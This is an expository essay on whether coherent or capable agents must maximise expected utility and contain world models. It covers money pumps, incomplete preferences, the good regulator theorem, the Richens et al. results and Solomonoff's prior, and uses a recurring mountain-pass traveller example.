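Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem uses a longer list of axioms and derives the probabilities from preferences. Suppose the traveller can bet for the same prize either on snow blocking the pass or on ten coin tosses, which have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the traveller prefers betting on snow to winning if the tosses produce any of 307 listed sequences, but prefers the coin bet when 308 are listed, their probability for snow lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. If an agent obeys Savage's axioms, a single set of probabilities fits all its comparisons of this kind. The theorem comes close to what Yudkowsky and Soares need, because it derives both beliefs and a utility function from choices alone.

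### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that breaking them leads to losses. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the behaviour of advanced AI. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, each strongly enough to pay $20 for a taxi ride. Starting in San Jose with $100, this person rides to San Francisco ($80 left), then to Oakland ($60), and then back to San Jose ($40), having spent $60 to end up where they started. No utility function over the three cities fits these preferences, because San Jose would need a higher utility than itself.

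Philosophers call this kind of scheme a money pump. This one works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Someone who knows that there are only three rides, and that refusing one ends the offers, will foresee that going to Oakland leads to San Jose. They prefer San Francisco to San Jose, so they stop in San Francisco after paying for one ride. Better money pumps are meant to work even on people who know every offer in advance. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of the four axioms, but Thornley points out that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

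Similar arguments apply to beliefs. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 40% chance that snow has blocked the pass and a 70% chance that it hasn't. Given those beliefs, 40 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the pass is blocked, and 70 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it is open. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay $1, so buying both guarantees a loss of 10 cents. Bets like these, called Dutch books, guarantee a loss for someone whose probabilities don't add up, but they don't limit what anyone should prefer.

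The complete class theorem comes closer to the paraphrase. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero probability. But this theorem also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

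### Preferences with gaps

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational people, according to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026). Many philosophers agree with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, explains that, in their view, rationality governs the judgements people make but doesn't require them to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill in their missing preferences without contradiction.

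Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Thornley compares two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Someone indifferent between them will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar, which shows that they were not indifferent. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) calls this the small improvement test. Developers usually collect preference data for AI systems by making people pick one of two alternatives, which hides the difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing a choice in this way can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

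Gaps in preferences also seem to allow a money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang proposed. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, since they prefer neither option to the other, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, losing a dollar. But unlike the taxi passenger, who wanted every ride, the owner of the egg could refuse either swap without going against any preference.

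Thornley therefore suggests that people should never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the owner keeps the album. People who follow this rule never have to act against their preferences, provided that they plan ahead, know what offers are coming and have transitive strict preferences. Such a person wouldn't have given up the egg and the dollar if all the options left were worse. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about someone who cannot compare scuba and safari holidays, and also concludes that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

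John Wentworth and David Lorell disagree. In *Why Not Subagents?* they imagine themselves sharing a pizza, which they can exchange for another only if both want to:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each sometimes gives up his veto, with probabilities set so that anchovy remains as likely as before. If the contract shifts ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, each man's expected utility rises by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with missing preferences like these has an incentive to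 fill them in, and so to become a utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell point out a weakness in their own argument. The two men ignore the future when someone offers them a pizza but consider it when signing the contract. If they planned ahead and knew that an offer of pepperoni was coming, they could accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni later and wouldn't need a contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or evolution, might supply the foresight that the agent lacks. That is possible, but it is a claim about how agents come about and doesn't show that every agent with gaps in its preferences chooses badly.

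In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) answers them with a more general version of Thornley's rule. The agent may follow any plan it now finds acceptable, unless another acceptable plan was strictly better earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when the agent is uncertain what will happen.

One worry is that an agent following the rule will gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences and end up behaving as if they were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can tell which one it will reach, but at the start it could have gone to either. He also proves a limit on how far the gaps can close for agents that face options they hadn't thought of.

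The dispute is partly about wording. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a commenter calls the title simply wrong and asks for a stronger case against completeness. Thornley's main point still holds, because a money pump works only if the agent follows a particular rule for choosing. His own rule has drawbacks, though, because an agent with gaps in its preferences must plan ahead and remember which offers it has refused, whereas a utility maximiser can ignore them.

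The division between prediction and steering can also survive without completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* shows that, under suitable conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the family ranks the first higher. David and John's utilities, for example, are a family of two. Describing the agent's goals then takes more than one utility function, but the goals remain distinct from its beliefs.

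### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that we learn very little about an agent from the fact that it obeys every axiom. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he reasons that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed.

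The first step is easy to prove. We can treat the whole history of what happens as the outcome and give the agent one point each time it does what it would in fact do. The taxi passenger then gets three points for three rides, and no other behavior scores higher. By this standard, the passenger spent $60 and got exactly the history they wanted. The axioms allow this because they don't specify what counts as an outcome. If "San Jose after a tour of the bay" and "San Jose without leaving" are different outcomes, the passenger's preferences are no longer circular.

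Shah's critics mostly accept the construction but dispute how much follows from it. The *Comment* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the reasons for being coherent do push agents towards goal-directed behaviour, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The clearest case is an agent that already cares about a few outcomes and can change its own habits, since it has a reason to drop any habit that wastes what it cares about. The philosopher Adam Bales is more sceptical. In Harris's summary of his work, he denies that AI will always avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict an agent's behaviour from knowing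 that it maximises expected utility.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell count only the final state of the world as an outcome, so utility depends only on that state. Suppose that a traveller can drive between any two of three towns each day and cares only about where they are on the last day. If staying put is optimal wherever they start, the first town must be at least as good as the second, since a traveller in the first could have driven to the second. The second must likewise be at least as good as the first, so the two are equally good, and the same reasoning applies to the third. Always staying put therefore maximises utility only if the traveller is indifferent between all three towns. Driving to the second town and staying there, however, is the best policy for a traveller who prefers the second town.

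The general proof works backwards from the last day. On any day, a state's value is the value of the best state reachable from it the next day. Total indifference is the only goal that fits a policy if and only if the policy's inconsistent choices link all the final states in this way.

This answers the objection that utility maximisation has no content. But the theorem applies only to an agent that knows the state of the world and the effect of every action, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails if part of the state is hidden. The theorem also yields no probabilities. A traveller who can't compare the three towns might also stay where they are, and would lose nothing by their own standards. To apply the result to a real agent, we also need a reason to think that it cares about final states. We have such a reason for an AI system that developers reward only for results, but it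 comes from facts about training, not from the axioms.

### Whether good predictors agree

Yudkowsky and Soares say that good predictors tend to agree, while good steerers may not. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that supports the claim about predictors, under one condition.

Imagine two forecasters who watch the pass every winter morning. Both think the daily chance that snow blocks it is fixed at either 30% or 50%. The first gives 30% a probability of 90%, and the second gives it a probability of 10%, so for the first morning they forecast 32% and 48%. Over the next 100 mornings, snow blocks the pass 30 times. This record is about 3,700 times as likely if the daily chance is 30% as if it is 50%, so both forecasts are now within a tenth of a percentage point of 30%.

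QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the general result. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero. As both agents see the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events approaches zero, with probability one according to Q. If P also gives zero probability to every event to which Q gives zero, this happens with probability one according to both.

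To agree on what is possible, two forecasters must agree about infinite records as well as finite ones. One forecaster might be certain that the daily chance of snow blocking the pass is 30%, and another that it is 50%. Both give some probability to any finite record of snow. Over an endless winter, though, the first is sure that snow will block the pass on 30% of mornings and the second is sure of 50%, so each rules out what the other expects, and no amount of data will change either forecaster's mind.

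Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the true chance were 70%, the two open-minded forecasters would both settle on 50%, the closest figure they had considered.

In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2008) proves results about particular sequences of data that apply after a finite number of observations. He is interested in forecasters who succeed, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The logarithmic score shows why two forecasters who never stop disagreeing can't both be predicting as well as possible. Suppose that every morning one forecaster gives a 30% chance that the pass is blocked and another gives 50%. A third who always says 40% beats the average of their two scores by 0.05 bits when the pass is blocked and 0.02 when it is open. After 1,000 mornings, the third is at least 20 bits ahead of at least one of them.

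Nothing similar happens with goals. A new snow report changes the traveller's and the courier's forecasts but not their utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow any assignment of utilities to outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some steering skills may be useful to everyone, much as driving lessons help people wherever they want to go.

Their contrast is therefore sound, with two qualifications. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes that agents see the same data, but agents with different goals will look for different information. And although the axioms leave goals free and better prediction doesn't guarantee that two minds will share them, minds with similar histories still might.

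### The fox and the grapes

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the separation of beliefs from goals with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they were probably sour. Suppose sweet grapes are worth 10 to the fox and sour ones nothing, and he first thinks these are 90% likely to be sweet. He jumps and fails to reach them. A rabbit who can jump higher then offers to fetch them in exchange for something worth 1 to the fox. At his original estimate, the fox's expected gain would be 8. But he now thinks the grapes are only 5% likely to be sweet, which makes them worth 0.5 to him, so he refuses. He has let his failure to reach the grapes change his prediction of how they taste.

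The fox's mistake was to change a belief without evidence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't rule this out, because his choices before and after the jump each make sense given his beliefs at the time. To rule it out, we need a rule about how beliefs should change over time, and a separate Dutch book argument supports one.

Someone who sees only the refusal can't be sure that the fox misjudged the taste of the grapes. He might still think they are 90% likely to be sweet but have lost his appetite, so sweet grapes are now worth only 0.56 to him. The expected value is about 0.5 either way. Savage separates belief from desire by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the circumstances, but his theorem provides no way to test this assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a mind that works well behaves, more or less, as if it had separate beliefs and goals, not that it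 stores them in separate parts.

### Consistent choices and wrong beliefs

Steele and Stefánsson describe normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether an agent's beliefs are reasonable and its desires appropriate. A traveller who is certain that snow never settles on a mountain pass can satisfy every axiom and still get stuck in the snow there. Researchers can therefore test whether people or language models choose consistently without learning whether their forecasts are accurate.

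The axioms also don't imply that anything satisfies them. They describe an agent whose preferences cover every possible lottery without conflict, and even three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries. Acting on such preferences is also harder than having them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara about agents that must compute their choices in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Such an agent can obey the axioms exactly for some simple classes of utility function, but for a large class of others it can only maximise its utility approximately.

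## Proofs that steering well requires predicting well

A traveller who chooses consistently but has wrong beliefs about snow will steer badly in winter. Several theorems start instead with an agent that reliably achieves its goals, and show how much its choices must reveal about how its environment works.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the outcome's entropy as low as possible. Entropy is the average number of bits that an efficient code needs to report which outcome occurred, so it is zero when the outcome never varies.

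They proved something narrower. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes the result, if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy and is also as simple as possible, its action is a deterministic function of the system's state. To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. If they lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator would stick to one.

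Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because every state of the system has a matching action. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that this covers only the simplest good regulators. A bigger problem is that a regulator can count as a model even if it ignores the state of the system. A traveller who takes the valley road every day always arrives by dinner, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. The traveller's action counts as a function of the snow on the pass, even though it is the same for any amount of snow. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object to the theorem for this reason. Low entropy isn't the same as success, either, since a traveller who spent every night in the car would also be a good regulator.

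A stricter result from control engineering, the internal model principle of the 1970s, is that a controller which perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a cruise control that holds a car's exact speed on any steady slope must keep supplying extra power after the speed is right, so it needs a part that can store a constant value. But the principle depends on strong assumptions that many agents don't meet.

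In 2021, John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator receives information about the system before it learns its goal, and has to store whatever it will need later. Suppose the traveller hears the forecast at breakfast, writes a note, and forgets everything else. At the fork they learn how much arriving by dinner is worth that day, and choose a road using only the note. If dinner is always worth 6, the note only has to name a road. If dinner could be worth anything from 0 to 10, naming a road isn't enough. A 30% chance of a blocked pass makes the pass worth 7, and a 35% chance makes it worth 6.5. On a day when dinner is worth 6.8, the traveller should take different roads under the two forecasts, so the forecasts need different notes. Any two different probabilities have some dinner value between them that makes the same difference, so the note must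 record the probability itself.

Wentworth proves a general version. If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best choices holds exactly the probabilities that the regulator's information supports. A constant policy would do badly on some of the goals, so it no longer qualifies. The result still applies only to a regulator that chooses perfectly.

### Adapting to a changed environment

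Changing the environment can have a similar effect to changing the goal. Distributional shifts are changes in how often things happen or in what causes what. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of these shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

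Suppose a road crew closes a barrier at the foot of the pass whenever snow blocks the road. In an ordinary winter, the traveller only needs to notice that closed barriers and snow go together. But if the crew goes on strike and leaves the barrier open, the traveller can no longer tell from it whether snow is blocking the road. If the crew closes it for a bicycle race in June, there is still no snow. A traveller who copes with all such changes must know that snow leads the crew to close the barrier and that closing the barrier doesn't bring snow.

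An onlooker could learn the same thing by watching which roads the traveller chose after each change. Richens and Everitt demonstrated this on synthetic data by recovering causal relationships from the policy of an agent with limited regret. Researchers already knew that a causal model is enough to find good policies after a shift. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows the converse, that finding such policies requires a causal model.

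### Goals of increasing depth

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, there is a fixed probability P that the next state is s′. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require several of these subgoals in order, and the number of subgoals is its depth, n. Two sequences can be joined by "or", so that achieving either is enough, and the longer one sets the depth. Richens and colleagues' example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

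An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

Pr(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition requires a deterministic policy, but it sets no condition on how the agent works or was trained, and it doesn't require the agent to obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's or Savage's axioms. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of P, with a limit on the error, for every combination of state, action and next state.

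### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the pass is open on 70% of mornings, and an onlooker wants to learn this number from an expert traveller who never mentions probabilities. The onlooker sets a goal that the traveller can meet in two ways. The traveller can either switch on the headlights, then try the pass ten times and get through at most k times, or sound the horn, then try ten times and get through more than k times. Using the headlights or the horn first commits the traveller to that option. After each attempt, the traveller returns to the fork.

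| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Horn |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Horn |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Headlights |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Headlights |

The onlooker raises k one step at a time. A perfect traveller switches from the horn to the headlights at k = 7 only if the chance that the pass is open lies between about 0.645 and 0.742. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at k = 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the onlooker the probabilities for the whole environment.

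The result is less precise if the traveller is imperfect. If δ is 0.5, the traveller may choose the worse branch as long as it offers at least half the chance of the better one. The traveller could then choose either branch at k = 6 and at k = 7, so the change could come at 6, 7 or 8.

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for getting back to the fork and taking the pass and one for the result. With the first action, N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, to show that the change can't be far from the expected number of successes. If P̂ is the onlooker's estimate,

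|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105, when n = 51 (25 attempts). It falls to √(0.5 / 4,500), or about 0.011, when n = 5,001.

| Largest error when P = 0.5 | n = 51 | n = 501 | n = 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.032 |

The last row is surprising, because an agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. Over thousands of attempts, though, one branch is almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail, unless k is close to the expected number of successes. An agent that picked the branch likely to fail would miss even this low standard. The proof also needs far fewer goals than the definition covers, since n either-or goals are enough for each transition.

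The limit is much weaker for rare events. Suppose an avalanche closes the pass on one morning in a thousand. With δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the limit allows an error of up to 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability, so the agent could treat avalanches as impossible. The theorem also considers only whether the agent achieves its goal, not how bad each failure is, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard while knowing nothing about an event that would kill it.

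### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. A traveller who cares only about the next step needs to know which road is more likely to lead where they want to be, but not how likely each road is.

The proof uses an environment in which the probability of moving from one state to another might be 1% or 99%, but is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, so nobody can work out the probability from the policy. With longer goals, the agent chooses between kinds of future, such as many successes or few, and it has to know the probability to choose well.

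Savage's theorem mostly concerns single choices of this kind, and it recovers what an agent appears to believe, which may be false. Richens and colleagues note that we may be able to fit beliefs and utilities even to a policy of acting at random. Their theorem recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

### A test on agents that break the assumptions

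Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of training, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and used goals of depth 10 to 600.

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But their average regret was low, and the method still worked reasonably well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For those trained on 500 steps, it was 0.171 at depth 10 and still 0.155 at depth 600.

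The remaining errors probably come from the agents' own estimates. Ten thousand steps give about 100 trials of each action in each state, and an estimate of a 20% chance based on 100 trials is typically wrong by about 0.03. This fits another result in the paper, that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the environment, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is right.

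The agents in the experiment were "model based", meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an onlooker can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one, so only the theorem supports that claim.

### Failures, coin tosses and fog

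The theorem requires the agent to do fairly well on every goal up to depth n. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can do this at every depth if it is deterministic and considers only its goal and the current state. Whatever failure rate we allow, such an agent will exceed it on some deep enough goal, because small shortfalls multiply. If an agent is 1% less reliable than the best agent at each of 300 steps, it will complete all of them less than 5% as often.

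Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time and certify those on which the agent performs well. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their limit on the error is 0.044 at n = 50, and it never falls below 0.031 however large n is. Their algorithm also needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a known environment but can't work out the probabilities in an unknown one. They prove that for transitions outside the certified set, a model built from the agent's behaviour must differ somewhat from the real environment.

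Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random, but only for failure rates δ below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the headlights and the horn, then carries out that choice, succeeds half the time for every k. Even the best agent can at most always succeed, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most one half, yet an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below one half, the method works, but with a larger error than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at depth 51 is at most 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. At depth 5,001, the bound for the random agent falls to 0.013.

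Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work for deterministic agents. The onlooker asks the traveller to choose between finding the pass blocked once and finding it open several times in a row. If the chance of a blocked pass is 0.3, a perfect traveller prefers three open mornings in a row (probability 0.343) to one blocked morning, but prefers one blocked morning to four open ones in a row (probability 0.240). From these two choices alone, the onlooker can infer that the chance of a blocked pass is between 0.276 and 0.318.

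More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds when the agent can't see the state of the environment, even if all states look the same to it. This works because the goals in his proof refer to the true states. After its first action, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. It needs to know the probability only to choose the first action, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw every state as the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

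*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states goals in terms of future observations and requires only low average regret. For environments the agent sees fully, the paper's limit on the average error shrinks as the goals get deeper, but never below the average regret. An agent with an average regret of 10% might therefore be completely wrong about some transitions and right about the rest, however deep the goals are.

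When the agent sees only part of the environment, Nayebi proves that betting for or against an event isn't enough to reveal its probability, because an agent that thinks the event 60% likely bets the same way as one that thinks it 90% likely. Having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries of known probability solves the problem, as it did for Savage and for Wentworth's traveller. If an agent has no regret on ten evenly spaced lotteries, its choices reveal the probabilities with a typical (root mean square) error of at most 0.05.

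His results also show when an agent needs memory. The fork might look exactly the same on two foggy mornings, though the radio forecast a 70% chance that the pass would be open on the first morning and a 30% chance on the second. A driver who remembers the forecast can bet correctly 70% of the time. One who has forgotten it must bet the same way on both mornings and will be right only half the time on average, a regret of about 29%. An agent with lower regret on such pairs of mornings must remember something that distinguishes them.

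These theorems don't recover everything about causes. Nayebi points out that knowing how likely each result of an action is doesn't settle what would have happened on the same morning if the traveller had taken the other road. Similarly, Richens and colleagues note that if an agent always sees two things change at the same moment, such as the snow and the barrier, the transition probabilities may fit either direction of causation. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

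### Intelligence without representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look again doesn't need an internal map, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from simple loops between sensing and acting. Valentino Braitenberg had imagined similar machines in the 1980s. One drives towards a lamp, apparently without representing it, because its two light sensors control its two wheels so that the wheel on the darker side turns faster.

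Richens and colleagues say that the development of "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without learning an explicit model, has largely supported Brooks, but they conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. The two positions conflict less than this suggests. The theorems show that an environment's probabilities or causes can be recovered from the choices of an agent that can switch among many goals or cope with many changes. They don't apply to the lamp-seeking vehicle, which has one goal and can pursue it by reacting to what it senses at each moment. Someone who could only watch the vehicle drive towards lamps would learn very little about the room.

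Brooks's claim is harder to defend for an agent that follows arbitrary instructions over long periods. If such an agent succeeds often enough, its policy must contain the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers should build the model separately, but the theorem doesn't show this. Training a policy directly may be a good way to acquire the same information, and may be easier than building a model and a planner that uses it.

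Virgo and colleagues reconcile the two sides differently, by redefining "model." They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of good states indefinitely. For example, the good states might be those in which the temperature is between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can then assign each of the agent's internal states the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur alongside that internal state while regulation continues. The assigned belief changes consistently as the agent's internal state responds to its sensors.

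Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. The traveller who always takes the valley road needs only one internal state. That state is compatible with any amount of snow, so the belief assigned to the traveller is that there could be any amount of snow. The observer also chooses which states count as good, and an observer who chose differently could assign the same agent different beliefs. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues is more general than Conant and Ashby's, but it can't show that a particular agent knows anything interesting.

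### Information in a policy and models that an agent uses

Richens and colleagues prove that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. They say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

An enormous table could list the best action for every goal and every history. An onlooker could work out the chance that the pass is open by looking up either-or goals in the table and combining the results. A machine that acted by looking up entries would never calculate that chance and couldn't report it if asked, because the information is spread over many entries that the machine doesn't combine. The machine doesn't use a model, though whoever compiled the table probably did.

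An agent might also have an accurate model but plan badly with it. The method would then underestimate what the agent knows, because the agent's failures would make the recovered model look worse than the agent's own model. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to find the part inside it that seems to represent the world, change that part, and see whether the agent's actions change to match.

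The definition of a world model used here includes information that isn't stored as a separate part, so the table contains one. By that definition, steering well towards many distant goals requires predictive information. The theorem doesn't imply that every such agent makes predictions and consults them before it acts. This stronger claim is more plausible for agents with limited memory, since a model and a planner take up far less space than the table.

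### Does predicting well require steering?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting well requires steering, partly because a good predictor must choose experiments. Choosing what to observe can save a lot of effort. Suppose snow covers a road above some point, and someone wants to find that point on a stretch of 1,024 metres. If they can choose where to look, they can halve the remaining stretch each time by checking its middle, so ten looks narrow it to one metre. Someone who only receives reports from random places needs about a thousand of them to narrow it to two metres. Since random reports also locate the point, steering makes prediction easier in this case but isn't necessary for it.

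Sometimes waiting for more data doesn't help. An observer might see which road each driver takes and when they arrive, but not know that every driver first rings the road office and takes the pass only if it is open. All the drivers on the pass arrive by lunch, so the observer predicts that the next one will too. This is right as long as drivers keep ringing. But if one sets off over the pass without ringing, the observer will put the chance of arriving by lunch at 100%, when it is really 70%. Even a million more records of drivers who rang first wouldn't correct this.

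*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates these two kinds of prediction. Passive models learn how observations tend to follow one another, while action-conditioned models learn how the environment responds to actions. Steering depends on the second kind. To learn it, someone has to act in ways that separate causes from coincidences, but that doesn't have to be the predictor. The observer could learn it without driving if some drivers chose their road by tossing a coin and the records showed which drivers they were.

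Held and Hein (1963), in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, found evidence that animals need to move to learn to guide their own movements by sight. They harnessed kittens in pairs, so that one walked in a circle and pulled the other along in a small carriage. Both saw much the same scenes, but the passengers later failed tests such as stretching out their paws towards an approaching surface. They soon caught up once they could walk about freely. The tests all measured action, so they don't show that the passengers were worse at predicting what they would see.

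Artificial agents can learn how to experiment by imitation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented and then used what it had found to reach a goal. When tested, the agents could discover and use causal links that never appeared in the recordings, but only if they could run their own experiments.

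A system could therefore predict well without steering anything, if others gather its data and the data include enough varied actions. Richens and colleagues cite some AI safety researchers who propose building such systems because they consider agents too dangerous. But prediction may be hard to keep separate from steering, because anyone could turn a system that accurately predicts the results of any action into an agent by adding a goal and a procedure for comparing plans.

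## The ideal agent written as mathematics

In 2000, Marcus Hutter wrote a formula for the best action of an agent, called AIXI, that knows nothing about its environment except that some program could produce it.

### Why some environments must count for more

Suppose the pass has been open on 20 mornings in a row, and someone wants to predict the 21st. There are 2²¹ possible records of 21 mornings. Only two of them begin with 20 open mornings, one ending with the pass open and the other with it blocked. If all the records are equally likely, the chance that the pass is open on the 21st is still 50%, unchanged by the first 20 mornings.

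Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, and David Wolpert proved the best-known ones in the 1990s. If every record is equally likely, all methods of prediction are right equally often on average, even the method of always betting against the pattern so far. Similarly for steering, if every way of attaching rewards to histories is equally likely, all policies have the same expected reward. The statistician Thomas Ferguson made a related point in 1967, when he wrote that cases in which one decision rule is best regardless of the facts are "rare and uninteresting". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes him with approval.

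To do better than chance on average, then, an agent must expect some environments more than others. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, because any positive weight, repeated infinitely many times, would add up to more than 1. But the no-free-lunch theorems do not specify which weights to use.

### Solomonoff's prior

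Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that the weight of a hypothesis should depend on the length of a program for it. His method needs a universal computer, which can run any program. The programs are strings of zeros and ones. A program of length L gets the weight 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin L times, so each extra bit halves the weight. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1.

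The prior probability of a sequence x is then the total weight of the programs p whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p)

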